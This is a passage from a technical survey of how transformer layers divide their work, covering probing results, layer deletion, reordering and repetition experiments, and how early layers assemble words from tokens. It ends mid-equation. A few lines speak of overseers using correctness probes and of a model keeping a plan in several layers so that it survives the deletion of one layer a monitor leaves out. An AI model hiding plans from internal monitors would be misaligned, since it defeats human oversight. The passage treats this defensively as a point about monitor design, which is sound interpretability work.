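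Niu and colleagues also re-examined Jawahar and colleagues' 2019 results for the 12-layer BERT, which covered surface properties such as sentence length, syntactic properties such as parse tree depth, and properties classed as semantic, such as tense. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.60 between each task's best layer and its pipeline position, but 0.27 without the surface tasks. With a new probe, trained from 20 random starting points, τ was 0.50 with the surface tasks and 0.13 without them. BERT's lower layers favour surface information, but these results do not show separate syntactic and semantic stages. The categories are also debatable, since Niu and colleagues agree that tense is arguably grammatical.

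### Word forms and general meaning in newer models

Unlike BERT, current chat models process text only from left to right and train on far more of it. Li and Subramani therefore probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for each word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes identified inflection with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at almost every depth, so grammar has no layers of its own in these results. Accuracy for the dictionary form began at 80 to 100 percent and then declined, though less in large left-to-right models than in BERT-like ones. The decline was steepest in Turkish, from 95 to 25 percent.

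Middle layers often capture broader meaning best. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) turned each layer's activations into a summary vector for a whole text and tested the vectors on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. They compared Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the recurrent model Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

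Skean and colleagues explain this by compression. They start from the similarities between all pairs of vectors and calculate the share of the variation that lies along each independent direction. The entropy of these shares is low when a few directions dominate. In models that predict the next token, entropy dipped markedly in the middle layers, which they interpret as a balance between keeping useful features and discarding noise. In some models, the dip may instead come from a few coordinates with extremely large values. Li and Subramani found a similar collapse in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and it coincided with such coordinates. Values reached about 8,000 in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A few coordinates this large can dominate the variation even if the layer has discarded nothing.

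The advantage of the middle layers is also smaller when linear probes are tested on classification tasks. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 54,000 linear probes on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, using 24 classification tasks in many languages. For probes on the residual stream, moving from the last layer to 60 percent depth changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. The choice of tasks may partly explain the contrast with the earlier gains, because a trained classifier can compensate for awkwardly scaled activations, whereas clustering cannot.

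The gain was larger, 2.0 to 3.5 points, when the probe read the rescaled vector that enters the MLP sublayer at the same depth. Rescaling adds no information, but it may stop a few very large token vectors from dominating the average over the text. Moving the probe by half a layer and rescaling the vector thus mattered more than moving the probe by 40 percent of the stack. With the rescaled vector, the best depth was around 70 percent in Qwen3 and near 50 percent in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

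A peak in the middle may also reflect the last layers as much as the middle ones. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in the training task, which for a language model is predicting the next token. Odonnat and colleagues found evidence for this kind of effect when they trained a model further on the task they were probing for. Before this training, intermediate layers did best on unfamiliar data, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

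### From single objects to analogies

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) varied how many objects the model had to relate, whereas most of the studies above compare layers on one kind of task at a time. The first experiment gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B short texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict properties of the object, such as whether it is edible. Other experiments tested whether two objects are related, like a church and an organ, and whether an analogy between two pairs is valid. Single-object properties were most readable in layers 2–7, relations between two objects in layers 8–12, and four-object analogies in layers 10–15.

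Distance could also explain this apparent hierarchy of abstraction, as in BERT, because analogies span more words than single objects. Another of Bogdan's experiments placed about 100 words of fixed filler after each text and trained the probes on the last word of the filler. The same properties then became readable in deeper layers, while filler placed before the text had almost no effect. Deep layers can therefore carry simple facts about distant words, without any increase in abstraction.

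In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the readability of relations and analogies peaked in layers 12–16 and again in layers 25–33. The second peak lies at 31–41 percent depth, close to where the small model's probes read relations best. The first, at 15–20 percent, has no counterpart in the small model. Bogdan speculates that the large model may run a local and a global hierarchy in parallel. Tests of grammar were inconclusive. In the small model, tense was most readable in layers 3–5, but the difference between simple and perfect forms became steadily more readable up to layer 14 and stayed readable after that. These experiments give little support to the common description of early layers as syntactic.

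### Correct answers and broad plateaus

For an overseer, a more useful property is whether an answer is true. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for it in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options. For each of 50 questions, they ran the model on the question with each option and recorded the activations at the last token. They subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers from the vector for the correct one:

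$$d_i = r_i - \tfrac{1}{3}\,(w_{i1} + w_{i2} + w_{i3}).$$

Here $r_i$ is the vector for question $i$ with its correct answer, and $w_{i1}$ to $w_{i3}$ are the vectors for the same question with each wrong answer. Every vector is first scaled to length 1. The average of the $d_i$ is the direction used on new questions, where the method picks the option whose vector points furthest along it. A conventional probe trained on the same examples scored within about two points of this method.

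The selected layers were 56 to 70 percent of the way through the stack. At those layers, the direction identified the right answer 45 to 80 percent of the time, while the option to which the model gave the highest probability was right 35 to 48 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy at each depth tested. The 65% figure for Qwen 1.5B comes from a separate evaluation and may not be exactly comparable with the rest of its column. A dash means there is no published figure.

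| Depth setting | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44.2 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 55.6 |
| 65% | – | 61.1 | – | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| 70% | 40.2 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 | 53.4 |
| 75% | 53.2 | 53.0 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 49.6 |
| 80% | 53.2 | 48.6 | 65.6 | 74.8 | 50.9 |
| 85% | – | – | – | 73.1 | 52.6 |
| 90% | 38.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 50.4 |

Only the two Qwen models have a clear peak near 70 percent depth. In Llama 8B, the best setting beats the shallowest by only 0.4 points, and Armstrong and colleagues tried nothing shallower, so accuracy might be just as high at 40 or 50 percent depth. Llama 1B does better at 75 percent depth than at 60 percent, the setting they selected using a separate set of questions. Gemma's scores at depths from 60 to 80 percent differ by less than 3 points, and the sampling error on the 500-question test is about 2 points.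 The results show that probes can read correctness in this range, but not that the models share a transition there.

Gemma's curve is a broad plateau, which is weak evidence for a boundary even when one layer scores highest. The highest-scoring layer on a plateau can depend on which questions the test includes. In the BERT data that Niu and colleagues re-examined, accuracy for tense differed by at most 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so its "best layer" could have been in the middle or near the top. Plateaus are also expected in a residual stream, because a property stays readable until some layer overwrites it. And a probe that is already nearly perfect cannot detect further processing of the property. A sharp rise or fall is better evidence, especially if several unrelated properties change at the same layer.

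### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to probing is that it shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this in their original paper. In the correctness study, Llama 8B was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's own probabilities favoured the right answer 29 percent of the time, while a direction fitted to 50 examples from the same set identified it 80 percent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the model represents the truth but that this information does not reach its output. The direction may instead have picked up something else that marks correct answers in this test, such as cautious wording. Either way, a probe can accurately detect information that the output does not reflect.

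Researchers have three main replies, each to a different part of the objection. Control tasks test whether a probe has only memorised its examples. Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label, trained the same kind of probe on these labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference, called selectivity, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, so those probes had found a pattern that extends across words. It was near zero for dictionary forms. A probe can learn random labels if it can tell the word forms apart, so these probes may only have recognised individual words. Small neural network probes usually had lower selectivity than linear probes, which suggests they used some of their extra capacity to memorise.

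Baselines show how much of a probe's result comes from the layers. In BERT, the embeddings alone gave the right part of speech for 89 percent of words, leaving 11 percent for the layers to explain. Results also depend on which examples are contrasted. When Armstrong and colleagues compared correct answers with no answer, instead of with wrong answers, they found a direction that was more consistent but much worse at identifying correct answers. In Gemma, it chose correctly 28 percent of the time, barely above chance, because it mainly detected that the text contained an answer.

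Neither controls nor baselines show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing what the model does. Li and Subramani took a step towards this by adding the average difference between past-tense and "-ing" forms to the activations of words like "jumped". In most models this readily changed the inflection, but they judged the change by their own probe and not by the text the model produced, so the experiment shows only that the probe responds to the direction. They also report that in models with a strong mid-layer collapse, the intervention worked less well in those layers although probe accuracy stayed high.

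A stronger test, called amnesic probing, erases the direction the probe uses and measures how much the model's predictions change. A large change indicates that later layers depended on information along that direction, though this may include other information that overlaps with the property. No change is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Low probe accuracy also doesn't show that the information has stopped affecting the model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that a text's exact wording can keep influencing a layer's representations even as linear probes get worse at identifying the tokens.

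When a probe detects a property equally well across many layers, interventions can also show at which of those layers the property affects the answer. Suppose a probe is equally accurate from layer 10 to layer 30, but erasing the property changes the model's answer only when it is erased at layer 15 or earlier. The layers above 15 still encode the property, but the answer no longer depends on it there. The probe's accuracy alone could not have shown this difference.

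## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

A probe only reads from the model. A cruder but more direct method is to remove a layer from a trained model, or run its layers in a different order, and measure how much the output changes. The weights stay fixed, so no layer can adapt to its new position. If the layers form stages, moving them across a stage boundary should do the most damage.

### The interventions

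To skip layer $\ell$, a researcher sets its update to zero, which makes $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$. Researchers usually call this zero ablation. The table shows how skipping and the other common interventions would change an eight-layer model, if layers 3 to 6 count as the middle.

| Intervention | Order in which the layers run |
|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Skip one layer | 1 2 3 5 6 7 8 |
| Exchange two neighbours | 1 2 3 5 4 6 7 8 |
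| Reverse the middle | 1 2 6 5 4 3 7 8 |
| Shuffle the middle | 1 2 5 3 6 4 7 8 |
| Run the middle in parallel | 1 2, then 3 to 6 side by side on the same input, then 7 8 |
| Fill the middle with one layer | 1 2 4 4 4 4 7 8 |
| Repeat layers in place | 1 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 6 6 7 8 |
| Repeat the middle as a block | 1 2 3 4 5 6 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

A short calculation shows what an exchange tests. Write $f$ and $g$ for the updates that two neighbouring layers would make to the stream $h$, and $J_f$ and $J_g$ for the matrices of derivatives that describe how each update responds to a small change in $h$. To first order, the two possible orders give

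$$f \text{ first: } h + f + g + J_g f, \qquad g \text{ first: } h + f + g + J_f g.$$

Swapping the two layers changes the result only by $J_g f - J_f g$, which is small whenever neither layer depends much on what the other has just written. Overwriting the first layer with a copy of the second changes the result by roughly $g - f$, so it is harmless only if the two layers make similar updates.

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) ran both tests and measured the KL divergence between the original and the altered output. In every model tested, exchanging two layers changed the output no more than overwriting one with the other. The effect of overwriting varied widely between models. In GPT-2 Medium, almost all neighbouring layers could replace each other with a divergence below 0.10, whereas in the much newer Qwen3-8B the average divergence was 1.13. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to do nearly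 the same thing in GPT-2 but not in Qwen3-8B. In two Pythia models, the gap between the tests grew during training, as one would expect if layers gradually develop different functions without coming to depend on their exact order.

### Sensitive ends and a tolerant middle

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using one million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. The altered models kept 72–95 percent of their original top predictions, except at the ends of the stack, where the damage was severe. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, as expected, since both layers still run.

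These percentages are for single tokens, and most useful outputs are longer. If each token independently had a 95 percent chance of staying the same, a 50-token answer would come out unchanged only 8 percent of the time ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). Many of the changes would be harmless, but a model can lose the ability to finish a calculation even when most of its predictions stay the same.

Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The altered models' predictions spread over much of the vocabulary rather than getting stuck on one word. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, converting a token's vector into the form that all later layers need. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

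The first layer is important in large models too. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports removing single layers from a set of models, including two with 80 layers, and perplexity rose above 10,000 when the first layer was missing. The layers that can be removed with the least damage are not always in the middle, however. Among the layers after the first, removing a deeper one did more damage, both in an ordinary model and in Keel, the design the paper proposes.

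*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a sharp boundary than Lad and colleagues' single-layer interventions. In a model with 36 layers, accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block contained layers from both sides of layer 6. Beyond layer 25, skipping changed from harmful to roughly neutral. The similarity between the layers' output distributions also changed at layers 6 and 25. Skipping a block that straddles layer 6 removes some early layers, which the model may need wherever the boundary lies, so the skipping result alone would be ambiguous. Repeating a block removes nothing, so the collapse there suggests that layers before the boundary cannot process the output of layers after it. The test covers only one model.

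### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues based their four stages on these interventions and other measurements in 16 models. The models came from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) and had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The first proposed stage is "detokenization", in which the model assembles tokens into words and names. The evidence for it is the damage at the first layer, early-layer attention that goes mostly to nearby tokens, and some early attention heads that join the pieces of a word.

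In the second stage, "feature engineering", the layers build up the meaning of each word in its context. Lad and colleagues tested this with a word-sense probe, which takes the activations for a word such as "bank" in two sentences and predicts whether the word means the same thing in both. The probe's accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. In these layers, the logit lens still gives high-entropy predictions, so the features seem to exist before the model turns them into a prediction.

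The paper's revised version contradicts itself about the KL divergence between these early predictions and the final one. One passage describes it as low throughout the early and middle layers, but the next describes a steady decline that begins around the middle. "Low" is almost certainly a mistake for "high", because a divergence that was already low would have little room to decline, and the paper's summary of this stage lists little progress towards the next token.

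The third stage, "prediction ensembling", starts around the midpoint. The evidence for it comes from single neurons in the MLP sublayers. An active neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, so the entries of $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ show how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each word in the vocabulary. Some neurons affect a few words far more than the rest. Lad and colleagues call such a neuron a prediction neuron if it raises those words' scores and a suppression neuron if it lowers them. The entries for both types have high kurtosis, with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the stack and are most common at roughly 85 percent depth. The logit lens's output approaches the final prediction fastest over the layers where these neurons become more common.

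To test whether such neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the last token of a 24-token context ends in "-ing". The probes used the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL, recorded one token earlier. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own prediction. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The evidence for "-ing" is therefore spread over many neurons, but the probes cannot show that the model combines their activations in the same way.

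In the last stage, "residual sharpening", prediction neurons become rarer, suppression neurons outnumber them, and MLP outputs are largest. These layers are proposed to remove unlikely words and set how confident the prediction should be. Lad and colleagues found that repeating five neighbouring layers in place lowered entropy if the layers came from the second half of the stack. Repeating layers at 80–90 percent depth also improved some benchmark scores. The fall in entropy alone would be weak evidence, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

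The interventions support only part of this scheme. They distinguish the first layer and, in some models, the last from the rest, but layers on both sides of the midpoint tolerate deletion. The evidence for a boundary between the second and third stages therefore comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens works poorly on early layers, so some of the high entropy before the midpoint may be an artifact of the lens. The neuron counts cover only direct effects on the vocabulary, so a neuron that affects the answer only through later layers would not count as a prediction neuron, even if its effect were large.

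An experiment in the paper's appendix gives better evidence for a change at the midpoint. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues moved a layer one place earlier and compared its output there with the usual outputs of that layer and its neighbours. In the first half, the moved MLP's output was more like that of the layer it displaced than like its own usual output. This is what we would expect from iterative refinement, where a layer makes whatever correction is due at its position. In the second half, a moved MLP kept producing its usual output, which had almost nothing in common with its neighbours' output. On this measure, the first half of the stack behaves more like iterative refinement and the second more like a set of specialised components.

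Lad and colleagues caution that the stage boundaries are approximate, that one layer may contribute to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow a different path from the average. They also did not determine why the models differ.

### Shuffling and reversing the middle

Swapping neighbours moves each layer by only one place, but Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They kept the first and last layers in place and rearranged a growing share of the middle, mainly in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They tested Llama on five benchmarks and rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance performance and 1 is the intact model's performance.

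Reversing or shuffling the middle layers lowered the scores gradually as the reordered section grew, but did less harm than skipping the same layers. The layers therefore still contribute something useful when run in the wrong order. Shuffling did less harm than reversal. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because reversal puts every pair of middle layers in the wrong order, while a random order keeps half of the pairs right on average.

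These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the four-stage proposal, in which all feature engineering finishes before prediction ensembling begins. If that were true, reversing even a short section centred on the midpoint should leave the model close to useless. The gradual decline suggests that many layers on either side of the midpoint can do part of their work in either order, but not that they all do the same work. When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, performance quickly fell to the level of guessing, far below the result of skipping those layers. The repeated updates pushed the residual stream away from the values that later layers normally receive.

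Running the middle layers in parallel and averaging their outputs did an amount of damage between that of skipping the layers and that of reversing them. Feeding the average back into the same layers, so that they ran three times, did the least damage of any variant. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that some layers contribute only after they receive the output of others. A second pass gives every layer the results of the first, even though the layers still don't run in their original order.

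Scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and on the ARC science questions, while tests of common sense held up better. In one GSM8K example, Llama 2 with some layers run in parallel set up the right sums for the price of three sets of clothes but then multiplied 16.50 by 3 and got 50.50. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends more on the order of the layers. For GSM8K, a simpler explanation is that the model has to write a long answer, and a single wrong token can spoil the result. ARC questions are multiple choice, so the decline there supports their interpretation better.

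Mistral 7B gave results much like Llama's, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Sun and colleagues also compared hidden states across Pythia models of very different sizes. In every model, regardless of depth, the last layer formed a group by itself, which is another reason not to locate the last stage by relative depth.

### Repeating layers: two conflicting results

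If each layer refines a prediction, running some layers twice might refine it further. Two widely noticed experiments found such gains, but at different depths. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), the developer David Noel Ng, who posts as dnhkng, describes repeating a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. The modified model took first place on a public ranking of open models. Ng writes that its scores improved on every benchmark in the ranking, but the published scores show a drop on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Repeating one layer did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng concludes that training creates circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

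In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated layers in four Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and tested the models on ten reasoning tasks. Repeating a single layer from the first 10 percent of the stack helped most, raising scores by 8.8 percent on average. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. They call the repeated part an attention layer and do not make clear whether the MLP sublayer is copied with it.

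The two interventions differ in almost every respect. Eyal and colleagues ran a layer twice in place, so each layer still received input from a familiar part of the stack. dnhkng sent the output of a block's last layer back to its first. The models also differ in size by a factor of at least 72. One result could hold for small models and the other for large ones, but other studies do not show a consistent pattern by size:

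- *CircuitProbe* (2026) found that repetition helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, by 0.4 to 10 percent, and harmed models with 7 billion or more.
- Eyal and colleagues briefly tried Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and report average gains of 8.4 and 6.8 percent from repeating the first layer.
- Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two and three times, and the model always stayed below its normal performance.
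- *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains when each extra pass is blended with the earlier state, which keeps the stream from drifting.

The best layers to repeat also vary by model. *CircuitProbe* cites successful blocks at layers 7–9 of Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12–14 of Devstral-24B, and no known rule predicts either location. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), where the model could learn to use the repetition late in training, the best of six blocks was usually the third or fourth. Middle layers are the most common choice, but the evidence does not show that every model has a single reasoning block at the same relative depth.

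### The search for a good block

Anyone who tries repeating enough different blocks will find one that seems to improve the model, even if repetition never helps. An 80-layer model such as Qwen2-72B contains $80 \times 81/2 = 3{,}240$ possible blocks of neighbouring layers. Suppose that repeating any of them leaves the true accuracy at 50 percent, and that a researcher tests each one on its own sample of 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the 3,240 scores will on average be almost 18 points too high. In practice the overestimate is smaller, because overlapping blocks behave alike and all blocks are tested on the same questions. The researcher can eliminate it only by testing the chosen block on new questions and not using those results to choose again.

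dnhkng's result partly meets this condition. The search used small tests of mathematics and emotional understanding, and the benchmarks in the public ranking played no part in it. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The claim that layers work only in blocks of about seven is less secure. In a later search on Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a single layer gave nearly all of the gain in emotional understanding that an eight-layer block gave.

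Eyal and colleagues' average is less exposed to selection than dnhkng's best block, because it covers all layers in the first tenth of the stack. But some of their tests are very small. One has 39 questions, so for a model that gets ten right, one more correct answer is a relative gain of 10 percent. Their chart of results by task shows the best of four variants for each model, which makes the gains look larger than a user could expect. They also give two incompatible figures for how much repeating the first layer once helps Pythia-160M on a test of finding the odd word out. In one passage the gain is 7 percent, and in another the score rises from 0.25 to 0.34, a relative gain of 36 percent. Their results on two further question-answering datasets are stronger evidence. There they trained a small added module to set how much of the repeated layer's output to use, and it used almost all of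 the output for early layers and much less for deep ones.

Repeating layers helped little in a stricter test on a larger model. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) chose which layers of Qwen3-8B to repeat without using the benchmarks, based on how well the altered model predicted a separate set of reasoning texts. With nine extra layer passes, accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on a harder mathematics test. Neither gain was statistically significant. They also found that many repetitions improved perplexity only by making an overconfident model less certain, so they rescaled each candidate's output scores before comparing candidates.

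Repeating layers can also raise a score by changing the length of the answers. In *I Tried Duplicating Layers in Qwen 3.5 to Reduce Hallucinations*, a developer describes an apparent jump in code generation from 7 to 79 percent. The original model had often used up its token limit on reasoning before reaching an answer, while the altered model answered at once. With a higher limit, the overall scores were 73 and 80 percent, probably a difference of one question, since the round percentages fit a 15-question test. Sukthanker and Cameron found a similar effect when they trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with repeated layers. It beat an otherwise identical model by 4.1 points, but forcing the ordinary model to answer before it reached its token limit raised that model's score by about 10 points. When they applied this rule to both models, the one with repeated layers still led by 2.5 points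 at equal compute. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not improve significantly with such training.

### What tolerance to damage proves

A model can tolerate the loss of a layer for at least two reasons, redundancy and self-repair. Suppose layer 20 adds 2 points to the score for "trumpet", which leads the second-ranked word by 5 points. With redundancy, the other layers provide enough support for "trumpet" that deleting layer 20 cuts the lead to 3 points without changing the prediction. With self-repair, later layers add 1.5 points more than usual when layer 20 is missing, so the lead shrinks by only half a point. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work that found self-repair in language models.

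Either hypothesis can explain both. If the layers refine an estimate, later layers correct the slightly worse estimate left by the deletion, as Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. If the layers form stages, a second component in the same stage may take over the job, or a later stage may be able to get the answer independently. One can measure the size of the repair by deleting a layer while holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values. In the example, the lead would then fall by the full 2 points. This measurement doesn't identify which of these mechanisms was responsible.

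The damage from deleting a layer is also hard to interpret, because zero ablation gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training. If a layer adds roughly the same vector to every token's residual stream, later layers will have adapted to it during training, and deletion removes this constant part along with anything specific to the text. Replacing the layer's output with its average would preserve the constant part, but Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation so that they could compare deletions directly with swaps. Some of the damage they measured, perhaps even at the first layer, may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs rather than the loss of a particular function.

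Further training can show how much of the harm is reversible. Sun and colleagues trained shortened versions of Llama 2 7B on ARC questions. This slowed the decline in performance when they had skipped less than 30 percent of the layers, but made performance worse when they had skipped more. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some open models and, after a small amount of further training, found little loss on common question-answering benchmarks. These recoveries do not show that the missing layers did nothing, because the remaining layers may have learned to do their work. Training on ARC can also improve ARC scores without restoring other abilities.

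The fact that a layer can be deleted without harming performance is also a poor reason to leave it out of a monitor. The model may represent the same plan in several layers and still act on it after one of them is deleted.

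## How early layers assemble words from tokens

A model cannot do without its first layer. Among other things, the early layers join the pieces of words that are split across several tokens. Researchers have traced this mechanism in more detail than that of any other proposed stage.

A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones according to statistics, not meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces refers to a direction, so the model has to recognise the combination, and "astern" is the first position where all four pieces are available. Lad and colleagues call this process detokenization, a term from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

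Models can assemble words even from token splits that did not appear in their training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the text of 20 benchmarks at random places, and instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4 percent of their normal performance. The models kept up to 90.8 percent when every character was a separate token.

### One split word in Llama 2

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with the word "unhappiness", split into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first two or three layers of Llama 2 7B, the last piece of a split word attends strongly to the pieces before it. This attention then falls by up to 90 percent. Over the next few layers, the MLP sublayers add updates that resemble the whole word.

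To check whether the vector at "appiness" represents the whole word, one can insert it into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5–7, the model correctly repeated 64 percent of the words its tokenizer splits. For about 23 percent, it failed with vectors from every layer. The model may still represent those words, but in a form it cannot read when the vector is inserted at the first layer.

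Kaplan and colleagues also split ordinary words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and deleted only the MLP updates that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85 to 18 percent, while deleting the same number of random updates changed it little. The method partly guarantees this drop, because the same lens selected the updates and scored the outcome. A second test avoids this problem by having the model name the capital of a country whose name was split. Deleting the whole-word updates cut accuracy from 88 to 41 percent, while deleting random updates cut it to 74 percent.

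As the word forms, its pieces become harder to detect. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify the current token and its neighbours. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of a split word or a name, but not at other tokens. Longer combinations of tokens can form in steps. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) followed the name "Layla", which was split into "L", "ay" and "la". After the first layer, "Lay" was readable at the second token, and after the fifth, the whole name was readable at the last token.

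### The Word Factory experiments

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the MLP. They took English words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially, so that they could compare each split word with its unsplit form. They measured canonicity, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the stream for the unsplit word, both taken at the second-to-last layer. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched that for the unsplit word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth. After "advance" + "d", for instance, Llama 2 predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

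They then paired a split that worked with one that failed, choosing pairs that shared one piece. In "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", the last position starts from the same embedding, so any difference there must come from the earlier piece through attention. In "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the earlier piece is the same, so the difference comes from the last piece.

For each pair, they copied one component's activation at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one and let the model finish. They measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word:

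$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}},$$

where each $s$ is the similarity to the unsplit form of the successful word. Across the pairs with the same last piece, patching the attention output of Layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful runs scored 0.91, so the patch closed $0.25/0.47 = 53$ percent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second in the stack. The table gives the main results for Llama 2 7B.

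| Shared piece | Successful split (canonicity) | Failed split (canonicity) | Gap closed by Layer 1 attention | Gap closed by Layer 1 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | at most 28% |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The attention patch also increased how often the model's top next-token prediction matched its top prediction for the successful word, from 3.5 percent to 27.6 percent. With a patch from an unrelated word, the predictions matched 3.9 percent of the time.

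Three of the 32 attention heads in Layer 1 account for most of the attention effect and together close 39 percent of the gap. Their output only weakly resembles the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. On an adapted measure, the same patch closed 50.8 percent of the gap for split words but 6.2 percent for pairs of ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is not simply what attention does between any two neighbouring tokens.

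How the MLP combines the pieces is less certain. Kaplan and colleagues proposed that it retrieves the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at normal strength and then declined, which they take as evidence against discrete retrieval. But scaling the output of an all-or-nothing lookup could also produce a smooth curve. Weakening the MLP's input would be a better test. The score of 0.78 without any output from this MLP also shows that other layers contribute a good deal.

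In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along, each within a window of two or three layers that moves about one layer deeper with each position. Replacing the streams at all the middle pieces with those from a failed run lowered canonicity by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words.

### Joining heads and the evidence from weights

Other researchers had already found attention heads that could assemble words from tokens. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) estimated how much each head contributes to the residual stream in Llama 2 7B. It identified "subword merging heads" in the lower layers, which contribute little except when the model processes a later piece of a word. Lad and colleagues found a similar head in Pythia 2.8B. In words such as "circumnavigate", it attends from the last piece to the earlier ones, most strongly to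 the first. They did not see this pattern in unrelated tokens.

All of these results depend on the texts the researchers chose. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided that choice by analysing the weights of the first attention layer in the smallest GPT-2, without running any text. GPT-2 adds a token embedding $e$ and a position vector $p$ before this layer. The score that a head gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$ therefore splits into six terms:

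$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

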